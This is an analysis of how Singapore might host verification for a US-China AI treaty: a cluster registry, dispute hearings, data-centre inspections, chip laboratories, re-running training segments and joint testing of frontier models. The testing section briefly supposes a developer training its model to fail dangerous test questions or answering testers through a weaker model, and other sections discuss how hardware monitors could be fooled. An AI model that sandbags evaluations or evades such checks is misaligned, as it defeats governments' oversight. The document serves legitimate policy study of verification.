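| Secretariat and registry | Offices and secure computers | Where the chips are, and how many | Staff and delegates from every member |
| Disputes commission | Hearing rooms and an archive | Evidence, some of it from spies | Commissioners, both governments' officials, witnesses |
| Inspecting data centres | Inspectors, at the data centre itself | The site's layout and what its chips are doing | Inspectors, into the inspected country |
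| Chip laboratory | Sample chips, microscopes, test equipment | Chip designs and security keys | Engineers from both rivals |
| Re-running training | A trusted cluster, plus parts of the model, code and data | Most of what the company knows about training | Engineers and guards from both rivals |
| Testing models | A secure link to the model, or a cluster that holds it | The model's weights and the test questions | Testers from both rivals |

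Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Roughly, oversight relies on people who examine what a developer is doing. Proof relies on evidence that the other side can check for itself, often with cryptography, and infrastructure relies on chips and data centres built to be checkable. Inspectors have to be near the data centres, most of which are not in Singapore, but anyone can check a good proof from anywhere. A neutral site could matter most for infrastructure, though a careless or partial host could also do the most damage there.

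### Keeping the registry and settling disputes

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a good idea of what a secretariat would do each day. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers had used for some leading models by mid-2025. A council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a Coalition Technical Body would run it.

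Each government would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

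Singapore could do this work well. The work needs offices, secure computers and a few hundred staff at most, which is within what the city already provides for other bodies. Secrecy is also a smaller problem because the technical body would pass everything it received to both the United States and China, so the registry would only have to keep their declarations secret from everyone else. That secrecy would still matter, since a complete list of the world's large AI clusters would be very useful to a saboteur.

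The registry's analysts could also look for undeclared clusters. Wasil and colleagues list five methods that need no permission from the suspected country: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Analysts can do most of this at a desk in any city. They would probably find the largest sites. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100s or the equivalent are hard to hide, that intelligence services can probably find those with about 10,000, and that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. *How to Catch a GPU* says its own figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis and that it did not investigate active concealment enough.

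Protecting whistleblowers would be a weak point for an office in Singapore. The draft asks governments to offer informants and their families asylum and safe travel. Singapore has not joined the 1951 Refugee Convention, so an engineer who flew there with evidence of a secret training run would have no clear right to stay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the methods that need the least preparation, so the problem would arise early. The host-country agreement could solve it by guaranteeing informants entry and onward passage to a country that would take them.

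A disputes commission would suit Singapore even better. Under the draft, a government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that failed, the council could ask the technical body for documents and closed technical sessions. Singapore can provide rooms, security and quick entry for these sessions, as it has for summits. Delegates would need visas in advance to meet these deadlines.

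The parties might want to show evidence from their intelligence services at these hearings. They could take it home afterwards, so the commission would not need to store much of it.

However, the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Moving the hearings to a more neutral city would not change this.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors have to be where the chips are to count them, compare their serial numbers with the register and install cameras. The draft calls for continuous checks at declared clusters, at first by inspectors with ongoing physical access. It also allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites a year in any one country. The inspected country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's request, and both that country and its accuser must approve the inspectors.

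These deadlines make Singapore a poor base for the inspectors themselves. A non-stop flight to the west coast of the United States takes about 15 hours, and many American data centres require a second flight inland. The flight to Beijing takes around six hours, so a team in Singapore would reach Chinese sites faster than American ones, which the Chinese government might not like. It would be better for inspectors to live near the largest sites. Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

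Singapore could still support the inspectors by training them, storing spare cameras and seals, and analysing what they send back. New inspectors could practise in Singapore's many large data centres, with the owners' consent. A practice inspection exposes few national secrets, so American and Chinese officials could attend one together before their governments agreed to any treaty.

The draft has the same weakness here as in disputes. A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so China could refuse one in China and the United States could refuse one at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes to stop it. (No member has ever requested one, though, so the rule is untested.)

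Inspectors would also need access to Taiwan's chip factories. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections there. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency.

Checking exported American chips is a smaller inspection job that may come sooner. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ways to check where these chips are, who uses them and for what. They focus on methods that could be in place in about a year, with US officials, exporters or accredited auditors doing the checks. Singapore could host such auditors quickly, since it has already offered to help American officials with chip checks. Avellar and Grunewald add that the methods could later help monitor international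 agreements. Hosting the auditors would therefore give Singapore useful experience, but auditors who began by enforcing American export controls on China would find it hard to present themselves to Beijing as neutral inspectors.

### Analysing chips in a laboratory

A verification system that relies on hardware needs someone to check the hardware. A chip that reports how much computing it has done is useless if its owner has altered it to report less. The designer or manufacturer could also have built in a hidden way to steal data.

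*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a joint facility where engineers from both sides examine the device together and neither side is ever alone with it. If American engineers instead tested the device in a closed laboratory and then handed it over, the Chinese would have to wonder what the Americans had done to it. Chinese engineers could test it again, but then the Americans would have the same worry.

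The work would include photographing a chip's circuits under powerful microscopes and comparing the images with the design files. Baker and colleagues list this comparison among the problems that still need research. It also exposes very valuable secrets, because an engineer checking whether an Nvidia chip matches its design has to see much of that design. Security keys are another risk, because a chip may prove its location by signing messages with a private key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

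US law could block this work. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company needs a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreigner. Nvidia would probably need one to show its design files to a Chinese engineer in Singapore, and perhaps even to a Singaporean one. China would presumably be just as reluctant to show Huawei's designs to Americans. Singapore's experience with INTERPOL's forensics laboratory would help with building the rooms and tracking samples, but not with getting the licences.

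Simpler devices look much more promising. Baker and colleagues describe two that would sit outside AI chips: taps that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical effects such as power use. Engineers could design these from scratch for verification and publish the designs, so nobody would have to reveal the design of a commercial chip. A laboratory in Singapore could take the devices apart, try to cheat them and publish the results.

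This could also start without a treaty. Shih and colleagues discuss how to make joint research on verification trustworthy to both sides, and IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes build technical capacity for verification together. Singapore has one and already brings many of the relevant researchers to its conferences. Joint work on open devices is probably the best first project for a laboratory there. It doesn't require secret models or a supply of frontier chips, and the researchers would learn from a failure without endangering anybody.

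### Re-running part of a training run

Inspectors can check a company's account of how it trained a model by re-running parts of the training. During training, a company regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. If the company declares what code and data it used to get from one checkpoint to the next, inspectors can load the first, repeat the training and see whether they arrive at the second. They would choose the segments at random after the company had committed to its records, so that it could not keep honest records only for the segments to be checked.

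If a company declared a run of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors with a thousand H100 chips could repeat 1% of it in about 29 days. That 1% is 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can do at most about 9.9×10¹⁴ operations a second in a common number format, so 4×10¹⁴ is a reasonable sustained rate. At that rate, a thousand chips would do 4×10¹⁷ operations a second and finish in 2.5 million seconds.

A cluster of a thousand chips would draw two megawatts if each chip needed two kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. That is about 0.14% of Singapore's data-centre capacity, which the government put at more than 1.4 gigawatts in 2024. Even a cluster ten times as large would use less than 1.5%, so electricity is unlikely to be the obstacle. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 chips, a thousand would cost about $31 million. All of these figures are rough, and newer chips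 are faster.

Whether 1% is enough depends on how much the company has faked. Suppose inspectors repeat 100 of 10,000 equal segments. If the company faked 500 segments, the chance of missing them all is less than 1%. If it faked 100, the chance is about 37%, and if it faked only ten, about 90%. A small sample is therefore much more likely to catch extensive faking than a few faked segments. Inspectors also can't learn anything about undeclared chips by re-running segments.

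Checking runs under the draft treaty would take much less computing than this example. The treaty would forbid the example's original run, and the re-run alone would be as large as the largest run it allows. The same thousand chips could repeat 1% of a run at the treaty's limit in about seven hours.

The harder problem is that inspectors need the checkpoint, the code and the data for each segment they repeat. A checkpoint from late in training is nearly as valuable as the finished model. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes how a neutral data centre might handle this:

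1. The company's own data centre produces cryptographic commitments as it works. These are short codes that reveal nothing useful about the data but would not match if someone changed it later.
2. The company sends the relevant data to the neutral centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, then run checks that both sides have approved.
4. Both sides learn the result, and the centre deletes the data in a way they can verify.

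The two rivals would jointly control what entered and left the building. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers without the other's consent if it feared an attack. Singapore would have to accept that a foreign government could destroy equipment on its territory at any moment, and would presumably insist on a method that could not start a fire.

Even with these controls, a host could seize the building by force or keep out people and equipment. The report proposes building several centres in different countries, so that no single host could threaten to shut the system down. That would suit Singapore politically, because China might accept a centre there more easily if another stood in a country it trusted more. The physical security of such a centre is still an unsolved problem, though. As of 2025, the technical barriers included security problems with no publicly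 known robust solution.

Chips would be a further difficulty because different types give slightly different results, so a fair re-run would ideally use the same type as the original. The centre might therefore need Nvidia chips for one company and Huawei chips for another. Washington would have to license Nvidia chips for a building that Chinese engineers could enter, which is close to what its export rules are meant to prevent. Even identical chips would give slightly different results, and a cheating company might use those differences to smuggle data out.

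A rival design would send nothing abroad. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, network taps record what the company's chips are doing, but the inspectors receive only signed codes similar to the commitments above. The company keeps the records, and the inspectors later pick some at random that it must enter into a secure computer for checking. Confidential data would stay inside the monitored facility, and the two sides would not need chips they both trusted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also tries to do without such chips.

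If this design works, it is the better choice, because American and Chinese companies would much rather keep their checkpoints at home. Singapore would then lose the most demanding task on the list, although it could still help to test the taps. A neutral cluster would be worth its risks mainly if the taps were easy to fool.

### Testing one American and one Chinese model

Singapore has some experience of testing AI with other countries. It published a joint testing report with Japan in February 2025, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports plans for a scheme, said to be the first of its kind in Asia, to accredit companies that look for weaknesses in AI products. Both help with voluntary testing, but in a test between rivals, each developer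 and its government may want their own model to look safe.

Suppose the US and Chinese governments agree to run a test in Singapore to learn whether the newest AI model from each country can find and exploit unknown flaws in power-grid software. This hypothetical case shows where such a test would run into trouble.

**Access.** The simplest method is to leave each model on its owner's servers and send it questions from Singapore over a secure connection, so that nobody in Singapore can steal the weights. But an American company could send back replies from a weaker model, and Washington could cut the connection with an order like the one it gave Anthropic in June 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander think the American and Chinese governments still have to settle several issues, including whether China should have access to American models at all.

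Moving the weights to Singapore would let the testers check the model more thoroughly and confirm that it is the one customers use. It would also be far more dangerous, because the weights could be stolen. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and in May the Trump administration said it would drop them. Because US rules have changed so quickly, the American company would want written permission before sending anything. The Chinese company would face its own government's rules on exporting technology. If it had already published its weights, as several Chinese developers have, sending them would reveal nothing new, but the testers would still have to check that the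 company was running the published version.

A compromise is to encrypt the weights before sending them and decrypt them only inside a protected part of the chip, which runs only code that both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart think basic versions of this will be available soon, but that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a government. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that stronger chips, which might be scarce at first, could then be used only for testing finished models, not for monitoring a whole training run. A small laboratory would be enough for such tests, which would suit Singapore because it has little land.

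Each side would probably write half the test questions and keep them secret until the test. If a company saw them early, it could train its model to fail the dangerous ones. The questions are also sensitive because a good question about attacking a power grid reveals what its author knows about power grids. If the Chinese tested an American company's model remotely, the company's servers would receive their questions in readable form, so the Chinese could safely use each question only once.

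Cryptography could help with this too. According to Lawfare, one party can run agreed code on its private data and let the other confirm that the result is genuine without seeing the data. Both sides would have to inspect the code first, since a dishonest test program could copy the model's weights. However, the people who wrote the test don't want the other side to read it closely. The two sides could open the program that runs the test to full inspection and hide only the questions, but they would still have to make sure the questions contained no harmful code.

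China's data laws could interfere at this stage. A Chinese company has to pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, and officials have wide discretion over what counts. Testers who asked for records of real conversations with Chinese users, or for part of the training data, might wait months for an answer. Invented test cases would avoid most of this problem.

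A testing team of ten might have four Americans, four Chinese and two people from other countries. American testers would have to be present when the Chinese model ran, and Chinese testers when the American model ran, or neither government would believe the result. Showing the Chinese members anything beyond the American model's answers might require a deemed-export licence. Beijing could also decline to let its best people go. Milli Chronicle (2026) reports that Beijing has limited the movement of staff at some AI firms expanding abroad.

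Singapore could issue the visas quickly, but it could not make either government send good engineers. The Lowy Institute's *Has Singapore made itself indispensable as a gateway for Chinese AI?* describes Singapore as enforcing both Beijing's technology controls and Washington's compliance requirements. That helps companies that want to do business with both countries, but it would also let either government's rules stop a joint test, since Singapore would probably respect them.

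The team can wipe a computer, but people remember what they have seen. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that human assessors might report only "yes" or "no" to each question. They might then accept a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for several years or, at the extreme, live in isolation. Singapore could enforce an employment ban on its own residents, but an American or Chinese tester would go home to a government with good reason to ask what they had learned.

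Washington and Beijing should agree on what they will publish about the results before anyone runs the test. Otherwise, if one country's model passed and the other's failed, the government whose model failed could object to the method. Under the draft treaty, the technical body's own officials would run such tests and might give governments a summary, and no government would gain access to a model it had not trained.

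A sensible rule for this test would be to tell both governments at the same time whether each model had crossed an agreed level of danger. Each developer would get the details of its own model's failures. If a model had found a real flaw in power-grid software, the software's maker would need to know before the public did. Singapore would have no say over the result and would publish it only if both governments asked.

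Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* favours this kind of narrow result for verification in general. One example is the claim that certain chips are only running finished models and not training new ones. A narrow claim is easier to prove without exposing everything else. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, calling for tests that third parties can run and others can repeat. Dong points out that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The method therefore has some support in both countries, though neither government has agreed to use it.

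The result would still be worth less than a passed inspection in other fields. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that tests in both countries are new and mostly lack common standards. It also notes that models change after release as developers update them and users discover new abilities, so a pass in Singapore would apply only to the version tested. More fundamentally, *Position* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that governments now want to make, and it classes Singapore's own testing framework as behavioural. It calls for evidence about what happens inside the model, which generally requires much more access than a remote connection provides.

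Remote access is still the better choice for a first test. Each country would keep its model weights in its own country, and the test would address only a modest claim about one danger. Either government could cheat, so neither should rely on the test to verify a treaty. But it would give their specialists practice in agreeing on questions, checking each other's code and handling a bad result, at little risk to either country's secrets. If the test went well, the governments could consider whether any laboratory, in Singapore or elsewhere, was secure enough to hold the models.
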